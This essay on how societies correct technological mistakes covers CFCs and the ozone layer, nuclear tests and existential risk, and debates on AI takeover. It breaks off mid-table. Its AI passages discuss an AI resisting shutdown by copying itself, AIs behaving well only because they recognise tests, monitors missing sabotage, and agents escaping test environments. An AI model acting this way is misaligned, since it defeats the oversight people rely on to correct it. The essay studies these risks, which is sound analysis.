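Morone and Woodhouse asked why no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe in the United States, even though nuclear reactors, synthetic chemicals and genetic engineering were all supposed to be very dangerous. They expected to find that regulators had bungled, and were surprised at how sensible the regulators' methods were.

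Trial and error works well, they argue, when errors are mild enough to bear and people learn of them fairly soon. When a technology does not meet these conditions, regulators should try to create them. Regulators should first assume the worst and set up safeguards that limit the damage from an error. They should then test the most important risks and watch what happens in practice. As they learn more, they should tighten or relax the safeguards.

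Research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to this ideal. In the 1970s many people feared that an altered bacterium would escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Some of the containment was physical, and some was biological, using a strain of bacteria that was very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists then tested worst-case scenarios. The results were reassuring, so the Institutes gradually dropped all the bans and most of the containment rules.

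Trial and error was harder to use with nuclear power. Engineers at first relied on a strong building around the reactor to contain an accident. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, so regulators concentrated on preventing meltdowns through backup systems and wide margins for error. Regulators could not test the worst case as the biologists had. A meltdown can take many different courses, so even several deliberate meltdowns would have left most questions unanswered. They therefore kept tightening the rules, and the public argument never ended.

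The lack of catastrophes is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers only a few decades in one country. An American company, Union Carbide, caused a disaster abroad in 1984, when a leak from its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. Morone and Woodhouse admit that luck and "delayed consequences yet to be faced" both contributed to the record. Their account of how regulators worked is more valuable than their evidence that the regulators' methods succeeded.

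The biologists' example is also good evidence that people don't have to choose between experiment and precaution. They could experiment freely by 1980 because they had been careful in 1976. Both Deutsch and his opponents could approve of what they did.

The method depends on somebody suspecting a danger. People could safeguard against epidemics because they had thought of them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, places risks from scientific research among the easier to manage and risks with newly identified causes among the harder. Chlorofluorocarbons are among the harder risks.

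### The ozone layer, 1930 to 2066

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure people if they leaked. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that are not toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and later in spray cans. CFCs corrected an earlier mistake, and they were safe by any test available at the time.

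The harm was hard to notice because it happened many kilometres above the ground. The British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air, said in 1973 that they constituted "no conceivable hazard", as quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*. Two years earlier, he had happened to compare figures with a chemist at Du Pont, the largest producer. The amount of CFCs in the air was close to the total that factories had ever made, so almost nothing was removing them.

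In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that winds would carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so each atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Since ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, Molina and Rowland expected each 1% loss of ozone to cause about 2% more skin cancer.

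Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Ozone levels fluctuate by as much as 25% from day to day, so most scientists doubted that they could detect a human-caused loss until it reached about 5%. Instead, they tested the steps of the theory separately. Using weather balloons, they found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, and fewer of them above about 15 kilometres, where ultraviolet light is stronger. In laboratories, ultraviolet lamps split CFCs and released chlorine. Within about a year, even the industry accepted these first steps. Scientists had traced a harm before they could observe it, which is an excellent example of what Popper called conjecture and criticism.

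Manufacturers still wanted to wait. An industry spokesman asked for "a better test in nature before demolishing a major industry", which had American sales of more than $400 million a year. More's principle would have partly supported him, because the danger was distant and had no known victims. But the test in nature was already under way. There was no second atmosphere for comparison, and CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years.

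In 1978 the American government took the easy first step of banning CFCs in most spray cans, for which manufacturers had good substitutes, but not in refrigerators. Morone and Woodhouse describe this as a way to gain time for research. Canada and Sweden also banned the sprays, and Norway and Denmark soon followed, but most European countries did not. A country that acted alone bore the whole expense and got only a small part of the benefit.

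Research then made the danger look smaller. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the world's ozone. By 1983 the estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. Pressure for new rules eased, and CFC production began to rise again.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. The Nobel-winning Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen recalled in an interview with Gräslund (2000) that no model had predicted this. Chemists had thought that part of the atmosphere was chemically inactive. They had overlooked tiny ice particles that form there below about minus 80°C and whose surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. Crutzen (2004) estimated that scientists took only about two years to identify the main processes and show that CFCs were responsible.

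In March 1985, shortly before the discovery became public, governments had agreed to cooperate on research. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to cut CFC production by half. It also required them to review the rules regularly as the science changed, and they soon strengthened it to a complete ban. Industrial countries stopped production by 1996.

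Nobody can take CFCs back out of the air, so people can only stop releasing more and wait. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme expected in their 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The last of these dates is 136 years after CFCs were introduced. Nobody raised the alarm for the first 44 of those years, and governments took another 13 to agree on a treaty.

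Waiting longer would have made ozone destruction grow faster than the amount of chlorine. Crutzen told Gräslund that chlorine destroys ozone roughly in proportion to the square of its concentration. In 2000 the stratosphere contained about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so chlorine was destroying ozone about 36 times as fast as it would naturally. At twelve times the natural amount, it would have destroyed ozone about 144 times as fast.

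### Method and luck

The largest piece of luck was that Du Pont made its compounds with chlorine instead of bromine. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) relays the journalist Brad Plumer's account of Crutzen's point that Du Pont could have built similar compounds with bromine, which as far as anyone knew would have worked equally well. Bromine is about 45 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone, and Plumer wrote that with bromine the hole might have spanned the globe by the 1970s. Du Pont's reasons for using chlorine had nothing to do with ozone, since nobody suspected a connection.

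A factor of 45 is between five and six doublings. If the amount of these compounds in the air doubled every five years, bromine would have caused the same damage more than 25 years sooner. This is a crude estimate of the time gained by luck. The ozone measurements that scientists later relied on began only in the late 1950s. If serious losses had started then, scientists might have had no record of normal ozone levels for comparison. Crutzen remembered that before about 1970 only a handful of people in the world were studying the ozone layer.

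The field grew because of a different scare. Around 1970, Crutzen and the American chemist Harold Johnston each realised that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners might destroy ozone. Johnston calculated that 500 of them could eliminate up to half of it. Governments funded research, and although few of the airliners were built, the researchers were ready when Molina and Rowland published. The hole also appeared over a continent with almost no inhabitants, so it revealed the danger while harming few people.

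Luck was only part of this success, however. Molina and Rowland had to ask what happened to a gas that everyone thought harmless, and other scientists had to test their answer. The spray-can ban reduced emissions while people were still arguing. Because of the 1985 treaty, diplomats were already talking when the hole was discovered. Without this work, chlorine would have kept accumulating, and the favourable chemistry would only have postponed the damage.

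Even good observers could be wrong about how well things were going. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse thought ozone damage might turn out somewhat smaller than first expected, and their chapter on ozone does not mention the Antarctic hole. Times Higher Education's *Emission to kill* confirms that scientists had greatly underestimated the danger until 1985. Scientists discovered the mistake because the British team had kept measuring, not because anyone had improved the models.

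The ozone case supports Deutsch on one point and counts against him on another. Curiosity about an apparently useless question led to the warning, and no regulator in 1930 could have asked for the right test. But people learned of the danger in time partly because the damage happened to build up slowly. They can improve their chances of catching other mistakes by measuring the air, the sea and the incidence of disease for decades, before they suspect any particular problem. Such records are cheap, but whoever pays for them usually won't know in advance what they will be used for.

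## Mistakes that disable the process of correction

Ozone loss left scientists able to measure it and governments able to act on what they found. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some disasters would leave nobody able to do either. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines existential risks as those that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom thinks this cannot work for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee these disasters and pay to prevent them. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) again argues for putting prevention first.

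Toby Ord makes the same argument in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage reproduced in Sindark's *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he warns that humanity lacks the foresight to avoid "mistakes from which we could never recover". He also sees a problem with disasters that people survive, telling Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that trial and error only really works while "we can still feel the sting of the last error". A government can compensate for forgetting by keeping records and paying for defences that nobody alive has needed, but records would be no help after an extinction.

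The sociologist Steve Fuller doubts that people can make such mistakes. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he claims that people lack the power to annihilate humanity and can recover from the errors of normal scientific progress. This may have been true so far, but technology keeps changing what people have the power to do. For example, between 1940 and 1945 it became possible to destroy a city with one bomb.

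### Four kinds of disabling error

Extinction is the only disabling error that is certain to be permanent. A war that killed half the world's people would be worse than anything in history, but the survivors would still have farms and libraries, and they would have a reason to ask what went wrong. Bostrom does not count a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He is less sure about an all-out war that left a few people living in Stone Age conditions.

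A tyranny disables correction only while it lasts. A worldwide Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes it as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, when soldiers refused to shoot or when another country won a war against them. A world government would face no foreign armies, and if its police and weapons needed no human operators, disobedient soldiers would be less of a threat to it, so it might last much longer.

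A society can also lose its institutions of criticism without falling to a tyrant. Courts, universities and newspapers may stay open but stop contradicting the people who pay for them. While this lasts, every other mistake is harder to correct. But this kind of loss is often the easiest to reverse, since people who remember why they wanted newspapers can found a new one.

Building AI systems that resist correction would be a new kind of disabling error. Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its factories and discovers that it gave the system the wrong goal. If the system has copied itself elsewhere and can stop anyone from switching it off, the company knows the remedy but cannot apply it.

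Deutsch does not want people to be able to rewrite an AGI at will. He does think an AGI would need to correct itself, since any ability based on guessing "must include means of correcting one's guesses" (Deutsch, 2019). Walker brought him together with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in 2023 for *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch told Pinker that no system can be both creative and obedient, that forcing an AGI to work for people would be slavery, and that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to cause a disaster. He would raise AGIs as members of society, much as parents raise children, and correct them through argument. Pinker replied that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so it could be brilliant at finding cures without wanting freedom.

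Whoever is right about that, an AI would disable correction if it refused to let people reprogram it and also took away their power to argue, vote and ignore its advice, but the refusal alone would not be enough.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also covers permanent stagnation. He uses the word "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but people can never develop beyond their present condition. A worldwide ban on research might therefore be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever repeal it, and he and Deutsch are close on this point.

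### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a civilization keeps trying new things, and each trial has a 1% chance of ruining it for good. Its chance of surviving 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

The civilization does much better if it learns to make each trial safer than the last. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% with each trial (to 0.95%, then about 0.90%), the civilization has about an 82% chance of surviving an endless series. The risks add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, so the chance of survival is close to e^−0.2.

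Let *p*ₙ be the chance that trial *n* ruins a civilization that has survived all the earlier trials. The chance of surviving every trial is the infinite product ∏(1 − *p*ₙ). If no trial is certain to be ruinous, this product is above zero exactly when the sum ∑*p*ₙ is finite. This is because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the logarithm of the product is finite exactly when the sum is.

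A falling risk is not always enough. If the risk is 1% on the first trial, half of 1% on the second, a third of 1% on the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit, although very slowly.

| Risk of ruin | Survive 100 trials | Survive 1,000 | Survive 1,000,000 | Survive an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1%, falling by 5% each time | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
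| 1% divided by the number of the trial | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |

The civilization in the bottom row is doomed in the long run, but its chance of survival stays above one half for about 10^30 trials. For any practical decision, the total risk over the period people care about matters more than whether the sum of the risks over infinitely many trials is finite.

People cannot learn from ruin after it happens, so they have to use harmless trials, near misses and theory to learn how to lower its risk. This works well when small failures have the same causes as large ones, as they often do in aviation, but badly when ruin would have a different cause. Faster progress can also cancel the gain in safety by increasing the number of trials. If the risk per trial falls by 5% a year but the number of trials grows by 10%, the yearly risk rises by about 4.5%.

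The same arithmetic applies to a society content with its present knowledge. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk never changed, humanity's chance of surviving it would fall to one half after about 690,000 years. Deutsch is therefore right that such a society would eventually perish, but if it faced only natural dangers, it would have a very long time to learn.

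Ord puts the total existential risk for this century far higher, at one in six, which the journalist Tom Chivers compared to Russian roulette. At that rate, the chance of survival would fall to one half in less than 400 years. Halting innovation would not remove all of this risk, since a society that stopped inventing today would still have its nuclear weapons.

Ord wants humanity to reach what he calls existential security, where the risk is "low and stays low" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction*, 2020). Even a low risk eventually leads to ruin if it stays constant, so it would have to keep falling. The Foundation's hostile review objects that, to achieve this security, Ord would give government agencies more money and power and create new international institutions. Popper's followers should take this objection seriously, because an institution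 powerful enough to stop every dangerous project might also be powerful enough to silence its critics.

### Deutsch's imperative

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch comes close to making it a moral rule to preserve the process of correction (premise 6). He asks whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes is the only moral imperative" (as quoted by Quotewise), and whether all other moral truths follow from it. The question comes in chapter 10, "A Dream of Socrates", where Socrates talks with the god Hermes (Chartable, *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction*).

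Putting a question into an imaginary dialogue does not commit Deutsch to a view, but some of his followers go further. In *Objective Morality II*, an episode of a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, Hall credits him with a new basis for morality.

The imperative is hard to defend as the whole of morality. Torturing a prisoner for fun is wrong even if everyone can still correct their mistakes. A defender can answer that the prisoner cannot think or argue freely under torture. One commenter on *Book Review* argues this way, insisting that the rule protects individuals as well as institutions and nations. But then any act that might kill one person, including driving to work, might break the rule. Nobody could live by such an absolute rule, so its defenders have to treat the loss of a whole civilization's means of correction as far worse than the loss of one person's.

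The dispute about precaution needs no stronger premise than the rule that nobody should destroy a civilization's means of correcting its mistakes. Taken literally, the rule forbids only acts that would destroy those means, and people may not know which acts would do so until it is too late. Anyone who accepts the rule therefore needs a policy for acts that *might* destroy them.

A policy that forbade every act that could conceivably disable error correction would be the blind pessimism that Deutsch attacks. A better test for a fallibilist is whether anyone has explained how the act could disable correction, and whether that explanation has survived serious attempts to refute it. "Something might go wrong" fails this test, but "this altered virus spreads through the air and kills most of the animals that catch it" may well pass.

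The imperative then supports a precautionary rule that an action should not go ahead if a specific account of how it could disable correction has survived criticism, unless holding back creates a comparable danger. This rule is stricter than the Rio Declaration, because ordinary benefits such as cheaper electricity cannot outweigh the danger. It is much narrower than the Wingspread statement, because it does not apply to a pesticide that kills bees or a drug with unpleasant side effects. The critic must first produce the account, and the proposer must then refute it or change the plan.

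Deutsch might say that holding back always creates a comparable danger, because it delays knowledge that people may need. But that claim should meet the same test, and pointing out in general that unforeseen problems will arise is not enough to meet it. The rule also bars regulators from protecting people by banning criticism of safety policy or by setting up an agency that no later government could abolish.

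The rule does not settle which choice to make when either one could disable the process of correction. An experiment on a virus might start a pandemic, but it might also be the only way to prepare for one that is already on its way. Choosing then requires judging which danger is more likely, which is difficult for Deutsch because he distrusts probabilities.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

A fallibilist can accept Bostrom's claim that nobody learns from extinction and still deny that people must therefore give up conjecture and criticism. People can discover that an idea is wrong before they act on it, so that the hypothesis, as Popper put it, dies in our stead. For example, a calculation can show that a machine is unsafe before anyone switches it on.

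One example in Bostrom's own paper is the speculation by some physicists that collisions in particle accelerators might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays already produce collisions with far higher energy densities than present accelerators do, without causing this disaster. Bostrom finds this reassuring, although he adds that some factor other than energy density might matter.

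The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had no natural experiment to rely on. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion then released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the air would lose its energy too quickly for this to happen. A fuller report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, used assumptions chosen to favour ignition and still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it.

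The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was watching, and the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Trinity is a good example of what the fallibilist has in mind. Somebody proposed a specific way in which the bomb could end the world, and others refuted it before the test. But only a few people could check the work, because it was secret. The report by Konopinski and his colleagues, dated 1946, conceded that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *The Precipice* (2020) remembered a 1943 study that found a safety margin of about ten million, but had read it many years earlier.

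Bostrom counts the Trinity test as the first existential risk that people created, even though we now know that the bomb could not physically have ignited the atmosphere. He reasons that people can act only on what they know at the time, and in 1945 the physicists could not be completely sure of this.

American weapons designers made a serious error in a related calculation nine years later. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, they exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the lithium-7 to do almost nothing, but fast neutrons made the lithium-7 produce tritium too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September.

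In *The Precipice*, Ord observes that the physicists got one of these thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. He thinks such a record was not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though he does not conclude that Trinity had a 50% chance of ending the world. Another comment on the review by Bayesian Investor says that Ord's main worry about Trinity is this kind of error in the model.

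Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had explained how much such errors matter in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a machine's safety report argues that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from possible mistakes in the report. Deutsch would not assign a probability to the argument being sound, but he can accept the practical lesson that people should test the safety argument as hard as they test the machine.

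The two cases also show that prior criticism is weakest where people treat an assumption as settled. Physicists looked for ways the bomb could destroy the world before Trinity, but the designers of Castle Bravo thought they knew how lithium-7 would behave, so they had little reason to look for an error there. They learned of their mistake because the explosion, though terrible, left them alive to study it.

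Bostrom describes a similar surprise in biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They could learn from the mistake because the virus does not infect people.

Criticism can replace a dangerous trial, but it works best with a wide margin of safety, harmless experiments on the most doubtful steps, and outsiders who are free to question the designers' assumptions. Without these, the fallibilist has no more right than anyone else to feel sure that criticism has eliminated the dangerous hypothesis.

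### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI developers will be in a much worse position than the bomb's designers. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people will have to make a dangerously powerful AI safe on the "first critical try". He thinks people with unlimited time and retries could solve the problem. He can therefore accept Deutsch's claim that problems are soluble and deny only that people will get enough attempts.

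Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four steps.

1. An AI may become so capable that it could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. Engineers can safely test only AIs that are not yet in that position.
3. Being in that position changes the situation so much that an AI may behave badly there even if it passed every test.
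4. If it does, nobody will be able to correct it.

The safety methods therefore have to work the first time they really matter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones. The mistake was simple, but NASA could learn from it only because it was still able to launch other missions.

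Much of the dispute is about step 3. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people do have to get the first critical try right, but can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. For example, researchers can train a weak AI to deceive them and see whether their methods detect the deception. Some failures have come early enough for investigators to study, including cases in 2026 when AI agents broke out of their test environments.

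In his 2024 essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He considers several ways AIs might become able to take over. A single AI might be able to do it alone, or several might do it by coordinating. Many AIs might also each seize some power without coordinating, quickly or slowly, and together leave people with none. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid ever putting a single AI in a position to take over alone, and that they should try. He expects the other situations to be harder to avoid if people use superhuman AIs throughout the economy.

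This correction matters because it makes the critical try partly a matter of choice. Suppose a company has ten AI monitors watching a powerful system, and each misses one sabotage attempt in five. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss about one attempt in ten million. But if there is a 1% chance that they all share a blind spot, perhaps because the company trained them in the same way, the chance that all ten miss an attempt is about 1%. Dividing power among many AIs therefore helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

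In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, objected that the 2025 book's argument depends on a sudden leap in AI abilities, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AIs improve gradually, each generation can give people some warning about the next. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap, because even gradual progress would eventually produce an AI that people could not stop. Gradual progress weakens step 3 because it makes the last harmless case a better guide to the first dangerous one, though Harms is right that it doesn't remove the dangerous case.

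In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes the main difficulty as generalization without room for mistakes. An AI that behaves well when it has no chance of taking over must still behave well when it has one. The task is more manageable because the AI only has to be safe in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. But an AI might behave well in a test because it recognizes the test, and then its good behaviour would be poor evidence that it is safe.

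Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more fallibilist reply in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He takes the danger seriously but denies that anyone can show from first principles that AIs will turn against people, because such reasoning depends on many hidden assumptions and has often predicted AI behaviour badly. This is a fair objection to anyone who is certain of disaster, but it is no reason to expect safety. A company's reasons for trusting its own AI may also depend on hidden assumptions, as did the best theory available to Castle Bravo's designers.

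Pinker and Deutsch discussed AI safety in 2023. Pinker expected people to discover the real problems as they built particular systems and saw the harm those systems did. Deutsch agreed about ordinary AI, and compared worrying about the safety of AGI to worrying about the safety of starships before anyone knows how they will work. He recalled that the railway killed a member of Parliament at its public debut. Railway engineers could learn from that death because a locomotive can kill only people in or near its path, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI whose first serious accident would leave no engineers alive to learn from it.

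Deutsch also doubts that an AI could improve itself explosively, because better hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but it does not show that people would act on it.

### Can a tiny probability win every argument?

Deutsch thinks that people who ask for a probability of doom have rigged the debate. He explained the trap to Pinker roughly as follows.

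1. If you answer zero or one, you imply that no evidence could ever change your mind, which a Bayesian (someone who measures belief by probabilities) forbids.
2. If you answer anything in between, even one in a million, your opponent replies that this is much too high for the end of the human race.
3. Since the loss would be infinite, any cost of avoiding it is worth paying.

So whatever number you give, your opponent "has already won the argument". Fuller makes a similar complaint when he compares the reasoning about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to outweigh any doubt that God exists.

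The trap depends on the infinite loss in step 3. If one counts only the 8 billion or so people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That is serious, but it would not justify a delay likely to cause 100,000 deaths. The result changes if possible future people count equally. Bostrom writes that including them multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much one discounts the future. If 10^16 people might live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them amounts to 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. Deutsch's complaint is fair against people who reason this way from tiny probabilities.

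Even if only survival matters, either side can point to a small chance of extinction. Suppose a ban on advanced AI lowers the chance that AI will destroy humanity by one in a million, but raises the chance that a natural pandemic will do so by two in a million. Someone who cared only about survival would oppose the ban. Nearly every policy has some tiny chance of leading to extinction, so showing that the chance is not zero isn't enough to decide between policies. People have to argue in detail about how much the risk differs between them.

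Many people who worry about AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. If he is right, large precautions can be justified without appealing to infinite losses or future generations. To answer him, Deutsch has to dispute the estimate.

Deutsch argues that such a number describes what is in somebody's mind and doesn't measure the real probability, which is unknowable. Earlier, in *Against Bayesianism*, Walker had asked him why nobody can predict the future of civilization. Deutsch replied that each new idea changes the effects of the others. He gave the example of a forecaster in 1900 who somehow learned that people would have nuclear power by the middle of the century. The forecaster might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because he could not have known that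 an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

A critic in the discussion *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* points out that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps. People who can't play as well as a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it will beat a beginner. Similarly, someone might have good reason to think that people would lose a conflict with a much more capable AI, even without knowing how they would lose. The analogy does not show that there will be a conflict, or that real life is as simple as chess.

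Pinker defended putting numbers on beliefs more generally. He told Deutsch that it is a kind of "cognitive hygiene", because it discourages people from mistaking a vivid story for a likely one. He also cited Philip Tetlock's research, in which forecasters who did this outperformed pundits. But Pinker admitted that when people are spectacularly ignorant, they may just be picking numbers at random. Tetlock could check his forecasters' predictions against what happened, but nobody would be left to check a correct prediction of human extinction. His results are therefore weak evidence that anyone can tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 20% chance.

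Walker mentioned the economist Ken Binmore's distinction, taken from the statistician Leonard Savage, between a "small world", where people can list what might happen and weigh it in advance, and a "large world", where they have to deal with events as they arise. Binmore thinks that Bayesian decision theory suits only small worlds. The future of AI is clearly a large one, so precise probabilities of doom deserve little trust. But people still have to judge disabling errors in advance, because they could not correct them afterwards.

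Deutsch makes rough judgements of this kind himself. He called a slave revolt the most plausible way for AGI to bring disaster, and said that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine than compare people's estimates, and that is usually the more useful discussion. But afterwards someone still has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to switch the machine on.

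## Faster growth of knowledge as protection, and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A society that misjudges a danger may still survive it if it knows enough and is rich enough to respond in time. Deutsch therefore sees rapid progress and wealth as protection against disasters that nobody foresees. In "Unsustainable", chapter 17 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he adds that people who only try to prevent the disasters they foresee will eventually fail even at that.

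One of Deutsch's examples is europium, a rare element that manufacturers used to produce the red in colour televisions. When he was a student, an acquaintance told him that the world had only enough europium for a few hundred million more sets, and took this as a sign that consumer society was about to collapse. Manufacturers later replaced those sets with flat screens that work differently. Deutsch similarly said in Walker's 2023 dialogue that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help to supply electricity. If people can't tell which research will save them, they have a reason to pursue a great deal of it. But uranium also led to the atomic bomb, which was just as hard to foresee.

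### What wealth and speed have done so far

Wealth helps protect people against some disasters. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people. The Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital, which explains part of the difference, but Chile was also much richer and had strict building codes. Chileans had written those codes after earlier earthquakes, so they were using their wealth to prepare for a danger they already knew about.

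Covid-19 is a better test of Deutsch's claim, because nobody had foreseen that particular virus. In January 2020 scientists designed a vaccine within days of learning the virus's genome, using methods that others had developed over decades, mostly for other purposes. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and more than a million people died before Western countries began vaccinating the public in December. Such fast development supports Deutsch's claim. But a virus that spread as easily and killed half of the people it infected would have done far more harm in those eleven months.

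Deutsch also told Pinker that civilization is in serious danger from "bad actors". Open societies might protect themselves by inventing faster than their enemies. A lead of several decades in weapons and defences would give them that long to prepare for whatever their enemies eventually built. Such leads vary a great deal. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years. The Dutch company ASML has almost no competition in making the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), thinks that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. But no lead gives much protection against a weapon that anyone can make at home once somebody has published the idea.

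### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

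He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they have sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features.

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
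- Countries have no reliable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be more than 1.2 billion people, but the survivors could still study what had gone wrong. So Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if people could recover from every such disaster and always keep correcting their errors. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

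In his main thought experiment, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

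Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could only have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing by telling them why. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after the first few cities were destroyed. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

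The story shows that nobody in 1933 had a good reason to rule out this bomb. The real laws of physics don't allow it, so the story doesn't show that there is a black ball in the urn. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at the wholesale price of electricity.

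Easy weapons are one of four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes.

| Bostrom's name | How devastation happens | His example |
|---|---|---|
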